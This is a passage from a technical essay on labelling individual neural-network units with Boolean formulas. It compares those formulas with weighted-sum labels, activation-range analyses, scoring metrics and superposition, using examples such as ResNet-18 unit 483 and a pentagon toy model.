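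Mu and Andreas kept the threshold and the score of Network Dissection and changed only the labels, which could now be Boolean formulas over concepts. They looked for formulas for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, using 1,105 concepts from a collection of annotated scenes. With that many concepts there are about 12 billion formulas of length three and more than 10³⁴ of length ten, so they could not try them all. They used beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates. The search first scores each concept by itself and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It joins each of these to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, which gives roughly 33,000 new formulas, and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this step until the formulas reach the maximum length.

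For unit 483, the best single concept was "water", with an IoU of 0.14. Adding a second concept gave "water OR river", at 0.15, and a third gave "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", at 0.16.

These are small gains, and it helps to see what produces them. The union consists of all the active pixels plus the inactive ones that the formula covers, so we can write the score as

IoU = (active pixels that the formula covers) / (all active pixels + inactive pixels that the formula covers)

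An OR extends the formula to new pixels. Active pixels increase the numerator of the IoU and inactive ones increase the denominator, so the IoU rises if the new area's ratio of active to inactive pixels is higher than the current IoU. Adding "river" to "water" therefore raises the IoU if the new area has more than 14 active pixels for every 100 inactive ones. AND NOT removes an area from the formula, which raises the IoU if that area's ratio of active to inactive pixels is lower than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.15, "NOT blue" improves the formula if the unit is active on less than about 13% of blue-water pixels.

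This condition is weak because the search requires only that blue water be a poorer match than the rest of the water. The unit is on at 0.5% of all positions, so it could respond to blue water 25 times as often as to an average pixel and still receive the label "NOT blue". A reader would normally take that label to mean that blueness switches the unit off.

### What Mu and Andreas found in 2020

Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas added little. The fit is still loose at 0.099. If a formula and a unit covered equal areas, each would overlap with about 18% of the other. Mu and Andreas suggest that the remaining mismatch may come from noise, errors by the units, or concepts missing from the dataset.

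Labels also became more distinctive as the formulas got longer. Only 42% of the single-word labels belonged to just one unit, and "pool table" was the best word for 15 units. At length three, 97% of the formulas were unique, and at length ten all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that units are more specialised than single words suggest. The evidence is weak, though, because there are so many possible formulas that two units that behave almost identically could easily get different ones.

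Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand, together with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups:

- 50 responded to a visual pattern whose concepts are also related in meaning, such as different kinds of tower.
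- 28 responded to a visual pattern whose concepts are not obviously related. One had the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures showed that it responded to vertical rails, for which the dataset had no word.
- 10 had a formula of the form "A AND NOT B" and responded to a narrower version of a concept, as unit 483 does with water.

The best-known example of the method comes from its smallest group. We also can't tell from a formula's shape whether a unit is polysemantic. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" reads like a list of unrelated things, and the rails they share are visible only in the pictures. The split between 69% and 31% therefore depends as much on the researchers' ability to spot common patterns as on the formulas.

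### Sentences instead of pictures

Mu and Andreas applied the same search to a network trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Each input is a pair of sentences instead of a pixel, and a unit counts as on when its activation is above zero. The concepts are simple properties of the text, such as whether the hypothesis contains the word "nobody", whether the premise contains a noun, or whether the two sentences share at least a certain fraction of their words.

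Many units followed crude shortcuts. One made a prediction of "contradiction" more likely when "man" appeared in the premise but not the hypothesis. Another activated mainly when the hypothesis contained "nobody", and its formula had an IoU of 0.465.

For each unit, Mu and Andreas also measured how accurate the whole network was on the inputs that switched the unit on. In the image network, accuracy was higher for units with better-fitting formulas (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language network it was lower (−0.60, with formulas of up to three concepts). A good fit is therefore no sign that the network is reasoning well. The two networks probably differ because of the choice of concepts. Recognising a kitchen depends on objects such as sinks and ovens, but no rule about single words can decide whether one sentence follows from another, so a unit that fits such a rule closely has probably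 picked up an accidental regularity in the training data.

A high score may not mean that the formula explains the unit. Unit 473 of the language network had an IoU of 0.586, well above the "nobody" unit, yet Mu and Andreas list its function as unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis, which is true of many sentence pairs. Any unit that is active most of the time will overlap heavily with any formula that is true most of the time. Scores from this network are therefore hard to compare with those from the image network, where all units are active at the same low rate.

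### Finding the best formula

Beam search discards candidates early, so it can miss the best formula. For years nobody knew how often this happened. Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin measured it in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, using an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU within certain limits. No concept may appear twice, each new concept must be joined to the whole formula so far, and the formula has a maximum length, which was three in their tests. The connectives also can't make a formula true where both of its parts are false, a restriction that permits AND, OR and AND NOT. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover some rules that a neuron might follow.

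The algorithm splits the IoU into parts that it can count separately. As in the equation above, it counts the active and inactive pixels that a formula covers, then divides each group into pixels with exactly one label and pixels with several. When a concept is added to a formula, OR keeps all single-label pixels from both the formula and the concept, AND removes them all, and AND NOT keeps only those from the original formula. The algorithm can therefore calculate their contribution to the new score from the old counts, without checking the images again.

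For pixels with several labels, the counts give only a range for how many pixels the combined formula covers. Suppose a picture has 100 active pixels of this kind, of which the formula covers 60 and the new concept covers 50. Joined with AND, they cover between 10 and 50 pixels, since they must overlap on at least 60 + 50 − 100 = 10. Joined with OR, they cover between 60 and 100.

The algorithm uses these ranges to calculate a ceiling and a floor on the IoU of each unfinished formula's extensions. It continues with the formula that has the highest ceiling and drops any formula whose ceiling is below the best floor found so far. The ceilings may be too high but are never too low, so the algorithm cannot drop the best formula. On Broden, a search took about 1.6 hours per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula would take about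 400 million hours.

They compared the results with those of beam search for three networks trained to recognise scenes, again using Broden.

| Network | Units for which beam search gave a different formula | Mean IoU of those units, beam search | Mean IoU of those units, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

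The beam held five formulas and the maximum length was three, so these percentages do not apply directly to Mu and Andreas's search, which had a wider beam and much longer formulas.

Beam search misses the best formula mainly when labels overlap. If no two labels share a pixel, joining concepts with AND matches no pixels and AND NOT removes none, so only OR is useful. Each concept then adds the same pixels whatever else the formula contains, so the good ones can be identified at the first step. When labels overlap, two concepts that fit badly on their own may fit well together. For unit 30 of ResNet-18, the best formula is "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. Beam search can reach it only if "table" or "dining room" is among the five best single concepts and "table AND dining room" is among the five best pairs. It instead returned a list of three kinds of room,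 with an IoU of 0.088.

Most of the gains are smaller than that, which seems more troubling for the labels than the errors themselves. For unit 41, the best formula is "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop", which scores 0.0691. Beam search found "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat", which scores 0.0687. Readers would form quite different ideas of the unit from these two labels, yet the scores differ by less than one per cent, and the second label arguably makes more sense. The algorithm guarantees the highest-scoring formula, which may not be the most accurate description of what the unit responds to.

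Sometimes two different formulas get exactly the same score for a unit. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search labelled it "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two labels differ only for ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has none, so it can't be used to check whether the unit would ignore them, as the first label implies. In DenseNet, 27% of the differences between the two searches were ties of this kind.

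### Replacing the human annotators

All these searches depend on pictures that people have annotated in detail. Such pictures are expensive, and a formula can't include a concept that the annotators left out. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user supply any list of words. A segmentation model divides each picture into regions and matches them to the words, marking where each concept appears. A beam search then looks for the best formula, as before.

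To measure how this affects fit, La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the 512 units of a ResNet-18 twice, once with human annotations and once with the model's. They divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and found a formula for each range. The mean IoU fell slightly in the weakest range, from 0.219 to 0.212, and rose in the strongest, from 0.070 to 0.079. Smaller tests with 50 units on other datasets gave mixed results for the strongest range. The score hardly changed on several datasets but dropped from 0.077 to 0.051 on Pascal VOC.

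The average fit is fairly well preserved, but many labels change. In the strongest range, the two versions shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player" for what is probably the same object. Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. These mistakes cannot be detected from the scores, because each version is scored against its own annotations. With the model's annotations, IoU measures how much the outputs of two neural networks overlap, and both could contain the same error.

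The method is most useful where suitable human annotations do not exist. La Rosa and Gilpin studied a network trained to tell bird species apart. When they tested it on annotated pictures of ordinary scenes, one unit matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, far above the usual scores, although the network's training pictures contained no pool tables. They then used bird pictures and a list of species, colours and body parts to obtain labels that a hundred participants rated 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 1.51 for labels from the ordinary scenes.

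### What a good fit leaves open

The "pool table" unit shows how much a formula depends on the probing dataset, the collection of pictures used to find the formula. The label may be quite correct for those pictures, since the unit was active in many of the places where pool tables appeared, but it helps little in predicting how the unit responds to birds. A formula summarizes where a unit responds strongly within one set of pictures, using the labels available for them, and leaves out all responses below the threshold.

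A formula also does not describe how the unit arrives at its response. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the presence or absence of a formula as proof that a network does or does not encode a concept. They used formulas to design altered images that changed the network's predictions, which is evidence that some labels identify things that affect the output. But a label can do that without matching the unit's internal computation. For example, the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" more likely detects rails, which all three have, than detects each object separately and joins the results with OR.

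The same doubt applies to unit 483's formula, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The unit might weigh blue against water. It might also respond to the murky green texture of ponds and have no input about blue, or add up many weak cues, none of which corresponds to a word in the formula. If these mechanisms all activated the unit at the same pixels, they would produce the same formula and IoU.

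## Does a Boolean formula capture what a neuron does?

A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Hampton's composite prototype, a model of how people combine concepts, has the same form, with attributes as the inputs and their importance as the weights. As long as every attribute is either present or absent, a weighted sum with a threshold is itself a Boolean function, so this similarity doesn't mean that a Boolean formula can only approximate a neuron.

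### Weighted sums and formulas

Suppose a unit has three inputs, which show whether a patch of a picture is blue, rippled and shiny. Each attribute adds 1 to the total, and the threshold is 1.5, so the unit is active for any patch with at least two of the three. Four of the eight possible kinds of patch activate the unit. If we describe each of those four with an AND and join the descriptions with OR, we get a formula that fits the unit perfectly. The same method works for any number of attributes, any weights and any threshold, so the existence of a perfect formula is no evidence against a prototype.

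The reverse also holds for the labels that Mu and Andreas's search produces. Since each concept appears only once and joins the whole formula so far, we can turn any such label into a weighted sum, one concept at a time:

- For "OR C", give C a weight large enough to lift any total above the threshold.
- For "AND C", give C a large weight and raise the threshold by the same amount.
- For "AND NOT C", give C a large negative weight.

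Unit 483's label, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", can be written as a weighted sum in which water and river each count 1, blue counts −2, and the total must exceed 0.5. The sum and the formula agree on all eight combinations of the three concepts. Every label the search can return is therefore compatible with a unit that only adds up evidence for and against.

A similar result exists for graded values. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) proves that for each formula in a certain class of fuzzy logic, one can construct a neuron that computes the same value, though the neuron may need input from earlier layers.

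A single weighted sum cannot express some Boolean rules, such as the rule from the amoeba example that size and shade must match, "(large AND dark) OR (small AND pale)". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain this limit geometrically in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*. The inputs that activate a ReLU unit, the most common type, all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so the unit can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary fits between them. The matching amoebas sit at opposite corners of a square and the mismatched ones at the other two, so no straight line separates the two groups.

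Two units can together implement the matching rule. One is inactive for large pale amoebas, the other is inactive for small dark ones, and only the matching amoebas activate both. A unit in a later layer could then respond when both are active. If a formula for this rule fitted a neuron well, it would show that the network does more than add up size and shade. But the formula uses each attribute twice, so the usual search cannot find it.

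### The length of a formula

A short prototype may need a very long formula. Written as a list of ANDs joined by OR, the rule "at least k of n attributes" needs a separate AND for each group of k attributes, because each group is just enough to pass. That makes 3 ANDs for two of three attributes, 15 for four of six (the pooled standard in Hampton's example) and 252 for five of ten. The prototype for five of ten needs only ten equal weights and a threshold. Nesting shortens the formula somewhat, but the result is hard to read.

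*A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* (2026) describes a way to avoid this explosion for whole ReLU networks, using a logic that allows values between 0 and 1. The method writes a formula for each neuron and connects the formulas the same way the neurons are connected. If a neuron's activation can exceed 1, several neurons replace it, each covering one unit of its range. For example, a neuron whose activation never exceeds 3.4 becomes four neurons. When the original would output 2.6, the four output 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.

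The resulting formula grows in proportion to the network's size instead of exponentially. It may help with formal proofs, but it is still about as large as the network, which is too large to use as a label.

### A rule that the search cannot find

The usual search cannot express even a "two of three" rule, such as one that accepts patches with at least two of the concepts "blue", "rippled" and "shiny". Suppose "shiny" comes last in the chain. If the search joins it with OR, the formula accepts every shiny patch, including those that are neither blue nor rippled. If it uses AND, the formula rejects patches that are blue and rippled but not shiny. AND NOT is worse, since it rejects every shiny patch. The same problem arises whichever concept comes last.

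If all eight kinds of patch are equally common, the best available label is "(blue AND rippled) OR shiny":

| Blue | Rippled | Shiny | Unit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | off | false |
| yes | no | no | off | false |
| no | yes | no | off | false |
| no | no | yes | off | **true** |
| yes | yes | no | on | true |
| yes | no | yes | on | true |
| no | yes | yes | on | true |
| yes | yes | yes | on | true |

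The unit and the label overlap on four of the five kinds of patch in their union, so the IoU is 0.8. The second-best label, "(blue OR rippled) AND shiny", misses one of the four kinds that activate the unit and scores 0.75. "Blue OR rippled" scores 0.67, and "blue" alone scores 0.6.

The label is misleading, even though an IoU of 0.8 would be extraordinary for a real unit. A reader would expect a shiny white car to activate the unit, but it doesn't. The reader would also conclude that shininess matters more than the other two attributes, although the unit weights all three equally. Swapping "shiny" with "blue" or "rippled" in the label gives exactly the same IoU.

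The label also depends on the choice of pictures. If each kind of patch with only one attribute were twice as common as each of the other kinds, the score for "(blue AND rippled) OR shiny" would drop to 0.67, and "(blue OR rippled) AND shiny" would win with 0.75. Shininess would then appear necessary rather than sufficient, even though the unit had not changed.

The formulas researchers have found for real image units have an IoU of around 0.1, so this restriction probably accounts for only a small part of the mismatch. A unit in a trained network also receives the outputs of the previous layer, which rarely correspond neatly to words like "blue". Still, the example shows that a label's AND and OR can come from the search rather than the unit.

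### Activations below the threshold

Weighted sums and formulas differ when responses are graded, but Mu and Andreas's formulas cover only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, included the weaker ones. For units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, they divided all the activations above zero into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. They then searched for the best three-concept formula for each range. A new shortcut made this practical by cutting the number of formulas the search had to score from about 40,000 to 129 on average.

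They also blocked one range of activations at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed.

| Activations | Mean IoU of the formulas | Units with only a default label | Predictions that changed when the range was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |
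| Top 0.5% only | 0.08 | not reported | 12.9% |

The weakest activations have the best-fitting formulas, but these formulas mean very little. Most are lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of label, which they call a default label, from networks that had never been trained. As with unit 473 of the language network, the scores are high because the activations and the labels both cover many positions. If a unit is on at half of all positions and a label covers a random half, their IoU is already 0.33.

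From the third activation range upwards, nearly all the labels are more specific. Some units respond to narrower versions of one concept as activation rises. For example, unit 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units respond to different concepts at different activation strengths. Unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic across all five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% using the top range alone. The new criterion is stricter, because a unit counts as monosemantic only if the labels of all its ranges are related, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that their judgments are subjective. Still, a unit that looks consistent in its top range will often respond to something else in lower ranges.

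The last column suggests that the network uses those lower activations, since blocking any one of the four upper ranges changed 11% to 14% of the predictions. But the strongest activations have a large influence for how few there are. Blocking just the top 0.5% had about as much effect as blocking a whole range.

Formulas also miss much of a unit's strongest activity. On average, the three-concept formula for the top 0.5% of activations covered only 15% of the positions where the unit was that active, and the unit was that active at only 18% of the positions the formula covered.

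### Weighted sums of concepts

If units add up evidence, a natural label is a list of concepts with weights. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, developed a method to find such lists. One of their units has the label

2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument

The unit's predicted activation for a picture is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the probability that the picture contains its concept. Mu and Andreas's method might give the label "crustacean OR wind instrument", which omits that a lobster activates the unit almost twice as strongly as a trumpet. The sum also predicts a stronger response to a picture with both than to a picture with either one alone, while the OR is true in all three cases.

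Oikarinen and Weng base their case for looking beyond the strongest activations on an experiment with ResNet-50, another image network. They set each unit's output to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each picture. They then ranked the pictures by how strongly each one activated the unit and calculated what share of the unit's total effect came from the highest-ranked ones.

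| Pictures that activate the unit most | Share of its total effect, all layers | Share of its total effect, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

In the last layer, a picture in the top 0.2% by activation contributes ten times as much to the unit's effect as an average picture. But these pictures are so rare that 98% of the effect comes from the others. Someone who knows only what activates the unit most strongly knows very little about its overall contribution.

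To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng need to know which concepts each picture contains. They get this from either the dataset's labels or SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits a picture. A regression that favours using few concepts selects the candidates. The method then adds these one at a time, up to ten, and stops when the next concept would raise the correlation between predicted and real activations by less than 0.02. For ResNet-50, the resulting explanations contain between four and five concepts on average.

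The labels were tested on pictures that had not been used to find them. A second, larger SigLIP model estimated which of a label's concepts were present in each picture and predicted the unit's activation.

| Method | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (one word) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect (one phrase) | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Weighted sum, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.34 |
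| Weighted sum, SigLIP labels | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The similarity between the two SigLIP models explains some of the advantage in the bottom row. With a different model as the predictor, the value fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which was still the best result.

These figures do not prove that sums describe units better than formulas do, because Oikarinen and Weng compared sums only with single words and phrases. Part of the gain must therefore come from using four or five concepts instead of one. Formulas improve on single words too. For the last layer of ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.05 for single words and 0.08 for formulas of three concepts, an increase of 60%. For the same layer of a ResNet-18 trained on the same kind of data, the correlation is about 66% higher for the weighted sum with dataset labels than for Network Dissection. These percentages are not directly comparable,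 because they measure different things and the labels differ in length and vocabulary. A fair test would give both methods the same concepts and the same number of them, and score both on the same new pictures.

Oikarinen and Weng prefer sums partly for practical reasons. Sums can describe graded activations directly, and finding one takes about four seconds per unit. They also object that five formulas of three concepts each are hard to understand as a description of one unit.

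But weighted sums also leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and checked whether the network still performed as before. A score of 0 means the predictions are no more useful than the unit's average activation, and 1 means a perfect replacement. The SigLIP version scored 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the best rival. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty is that many units have no simple description.

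### Activation ranges in language models

In language models too, one unit can respond to different concepts at different strengths. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded the activations of units in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B for texts from known categories, such as news about sport, business or technology. Each unit's activations for a category formed roughly a bell curve. The curves for different categories had different centres and often overlapped little in the units that responded most strongly to a category, but they overlapped much more in early layers and in less responsive units.

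One Llama unit responded mainly to business news. Stories near the centre of its business range were about banks and company earnings. Business stories with a lot of technology, such as one about demand for Oracle's databases, were near the upper end, and stories with more world news were near the lower end. A weighted sum would produce this pattern if technology had a larger weight than business and world news had a smaller one. This is only an illustration because it rests on a handful of stories.

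Haider and colleagues then tested whether the ranges matter to the model's output. For each category, they defined a range within 2.5 standard deviations of the average activation. They tried to make the model fail on that category by setting the most relevant units to zero, either for all texts or only when a unit's activation fell within the range. In GPT-2, the first method lowered accuracy on the chosen news category by 87 percentage points and on the others by 16. The second lowered it by 85 points and 6 points. In Llama, both methods lowered accuracy on the chosen category by about 93 points, but the first also lowered accuracy on the others by 66 points, and the second still lowered it by 48.

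The equal damage to the chosen category is almost guaranteed, since the range contains nearly all of that category's activations. How much the other categories keep is more informative, because they can keep something only if some of their activations fall outside the range. The experiment therefore confirms that categories differ in typical strength. But the separation is far from clean, since two ranges of this width overlap unless their centres are five standard deviations apart, and the losses in Llama suggest that many were much closer.

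A yes-or-no label like "business OR technology" would correctly list what activates such a unit but omit the differences in how strongly it activates. Stronger activation also doesn't necessarily mean a better example of the same concept. The Llama unit activated more strongly for business stories that were partly about something else.

### Which scores notice a bad label?

All these comparisons depend on the score used. Oikarinen and colleagues tested popular scores by removing half of a correct concept's labels or adding an equal number of wrong ones, and many of the scores often failed to drop in at least one of the two tests. Removing labels imitates a concept that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats, and adding wrong ones imitates a concept that is too broad, such as "animal".

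A small calculation shows why some scores fail. Suppose a unit is active for 100 out of 10,000 pictures and a label applies to exactly those 100. Every score in the table below then starts at 1. Removing half of the labels leaves 50 labeled pictures, while adding 100 wrong labels to the original 100 makes 200. The last two columns give the share of real units for which Oikarinen and colleagues found that the score dropped by more than 0.001.

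| Score | Half the labels missing | 100 wrong labels added | Real units: drop after removing labels | Real units: drop after adding labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 | 23.8% | 70.4% |

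Recall is the share of activating pictures that the label describes. For the imagined pet neuron, recall is the same for "animal" and "pet". Precision is the share of pictures described by the label that activate the unit, and it is the same for "dog" and "pet".

AUC (the area under the ROC curve) barely changes when the 100 wrong labels are added. For a random pair of pictures, one active and one inactive, AUC is the probability that the label applies only to the active one, plus half the probability that it applies to both or neither. The wrong labels affect only 1% of the 9,900 inactive pictures, so they have little effect on this probability. For a unit that is active for just 10 pictures, doubling the number of labels would lower AUC by only 0.0005, too little to count as a drop in the test. Accuracy has the same problem, because it mostly reflects the thousands of pictures that are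 neither active nor labelled.

Intersection over union (IoU) excludes pictures that neither activate the neuron nor have the label. Its denominator is the number of remaining pictures, so if that number is 100, wrongly labelling 100 more pictures doubles it, regardless of the dataset's size.

These weaknesses matter for formulas because adding a concept with OR can never lower recall. A search that maximised recall would keep adding concepts until the formula covered everything. Researchers often show people the pictures that activate a unit most and ask whether a label fits them, but this also measures little more than recall. The 71% approval that raters gave Bau and colleagues' labels is therefore weak evidence that the labels were narrow enough.

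Automated tests can also fail in the other direction, by giving high scores to labels that are too narrow. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates pictures from a label with a text-to-image model and checks whether they activate the unit more than ordinary pictures do. In ResNet-18's output layer, where the right labels are known, correct labels scored 0.98 and random ones 0.47 on a version of AUC that starts from the labelled pictures instead of the active ones. The method therefore clearly separates right labels from unrelated ones. But generated black cats would strongly activate a unit for all cats, so "black cat" would score well too. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this version of AUC dropped for only 53% of units when half the labels were missing.

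IoU passed both tests, but its values were highest for the meaningless colour labels of the weakest range. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how reliably each score ranks correct labels above wrong ones for units whose function is known. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that scores based on graded activations did better because a threshold discards useful information.

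### The case for formulas

Formulas still have practical advantages despite these results. A label with three concepts is easy to remember, and anyone can check it. The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is either true or false of any patch, so a strong response to a blue lake is a clear counterexample. A weighted sum predicts a number that will nearly always be slightly wrong, so deciding whether the error is large enough to reject it requires statistics over many pictures.

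A formula may also be enough for someone who only wants to know what makes a unit respond strongly. Strong responses are rare, but each has an unusually large effect on the output. The more complete alternative has so far captured little of what units contribute to the network, as the score of 0.07 shows.

Some of the faults are easy to fix. A search could allow "at least two of blue, rippled and shiny" as a label, which is as short and checkable as the existing ones and describes the example unit exactly. Such a label would still need a threshold for when the unit counts as active, and the choice of threshold can hide some of what the unit responds to. Oikarinen and Weng's unit 136 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so a formula that correctly describes its strongest responses could leave out the animals.

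## Do polysemantic neurons and superposition break logical description?

Researchers inspecting units by hand have judged between 31% and 85% of them polysemantic, depending on how much of the activation range they looked at. The usual explanation is superposition, the overlap of feature directions. Polysemanticity and superposition are different things, and neither rules out logical description in general, even though a polysemantic neuron does not stand for a single concept.

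### How the choice of axes creates formulas

Polysemanticity is a property of neurons, and it can occur even when feature directions do not overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a property of the directions themselves, which must overlap while still letting a single decoder recover every feature to within a set error.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores water on neuron 1 and blue on neuron 2. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, they stay at right angles and the layer holds exactly the same information, but each neuron now responds to both features:

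| Water | Blue | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| no | yes | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| yes | yes | 1.41 | 0 |

If a neuron counts as on above 0.5, "water OR blue" fits neuron 1 and "blue AND NOT water" fits neuron 2, each with an IoU of 1. Yet a later layer can recover the original features exactly. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2, divided by 1.41, gives water, and their sum divided by 1.41 gives blue. If the later layer reads the features this way, the network never uses "water OR blue" as a concept. A label like "A OR B OR C" may likewise show only that three feature directions happen to point partly along the same neuron's axis.

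But the axes are not always arbitrary. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the directions before it changes what the layer computes. Bau and colleagues' rotation test showed that the original axes of an AlexNet layer mattered. An OR label on a neuron could therefore reflect a real grouping or an accident of the axes, and the formula's score is the same in both cases.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has enough of them for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on small networks of this kind. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and training kept them there. The number of polysemantic neurons therefore does not measure superposition.

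### Five features in two dimensions

A plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other. But suppose a network stores five features there as unit-length directions, spaced 72 degrees apart in the order dog, invoice, violin, snow, Paris. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced small networks that learn arrangements like this, including pentagons.

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. We read a feature by projecting this sum onto the feature's direction. An active feature contributes 1 to its own readout, cos 72° = 0.31 to each neighbour's, and cos 144° = −0.81 to each of the other two features'. A feature counts as present if its readout is above 0.5.

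| Active | Dog | Invoice | Violin | Snow | Paris | Read as present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | dog |
| dog, invoice | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 | dog, invoice |
| dog, violin | 0.19 | **0.62** | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 | **invoice** |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **none** |

Single features and neighbouring pairs are read out correctly. But when a dog appears with a violin, their two directions add up to a vector that points exactly along "invoice". The readout for the absent invoice is 2 cos 72°, about 0.62, while the readouts for the dog and the violin both fall below the threshold.

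This looks a little like human overextension, since the network accepts something it should reject, but the cause is different. Human overextension follows resemblance, and an invoice resembles neither a dog nor a violin. If "snow" and "invoice" swapped places in the plane, the same input would produce a false reading of snow, although no concept's meaning had changed.

The errors also occur at different steps, since people overextend when they judge a conjunction, while the misreading in the pentagon occurs when a single feature is read. An AND applied to the yes-or-no readings would receive some wrong inputs, but it would still obey logic, because it could never be true when one of its inputs was false.

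In a real network, the two kinds of error may be harder to tell apart. Training can cluster features that often occur together, as Prieto and colleagues found in small models that Shi and colleagues review. Interference would then fall mostly on related concepts and could look like a judgment of similarity. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to find cases where the angles between feature directions don't match similarity of meaning, and check whether the errors still follow the angles.

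### Why sparsity and the decoder matter

With one or two features active, the pentagon fails only when two non-neighbouring features are active together. If features are active independently, this failure occurs for roughly one input in 500 when each is active 2% of the time, and for more than one in ten when each is active 20% of the time. The reliability of the same directions therefore depends on how sparse the features are.

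A better decoder can also correct the errors. If at most two features are active, each at full strength, it can search for the combination that produces the observed vector. A dog and a violin together give a vector of length 0.62, while an invoice alone gives one of length 1, so the decoder can tell them apart. It can't do this if features vary in strength, because an invoice at strength 0.62 gives the same vector as a dog with a violin. No decoder can distinguish all five features at full strength from none, because the five vectors sum to zero.

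Shi and colleagues organise the theory of superposition around this dependence on the decoder. Their simplest example stores two features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. A linear decoder can account for at most half of the variation in either feature. A ReLU decoder, which reads positive values as one feature and negative values as the other, is wrong only when both are active. If each feature is active 2% of the time, the ReLU decoder accounts for 98% of the variation.

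In larger spaces, the needed width depends on how many features are active at once. It grows roughly with the square of that number if a single linear map must read every combination accurately, and roughly in proportion to it if a decoder can search for a sparse explanation. Going from 10 to 50 active features would multiply the width by about 25 for the linear map, ignoring logarithms, and by less than 5 for the search. A network layer cannot run such a search. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that the model it studies has only a linear transformation and a nonlinearity, which makes it much weaker than such search algorithms.

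Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) emphasise in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that when there are more features than dimensions, no linear readout can recover every feature's exact value, but a readout with a threshold can still correctly recover whether each feature is present. A Boolean formula needs only that yes or no, so it tolerates interference that would distort a graded description.

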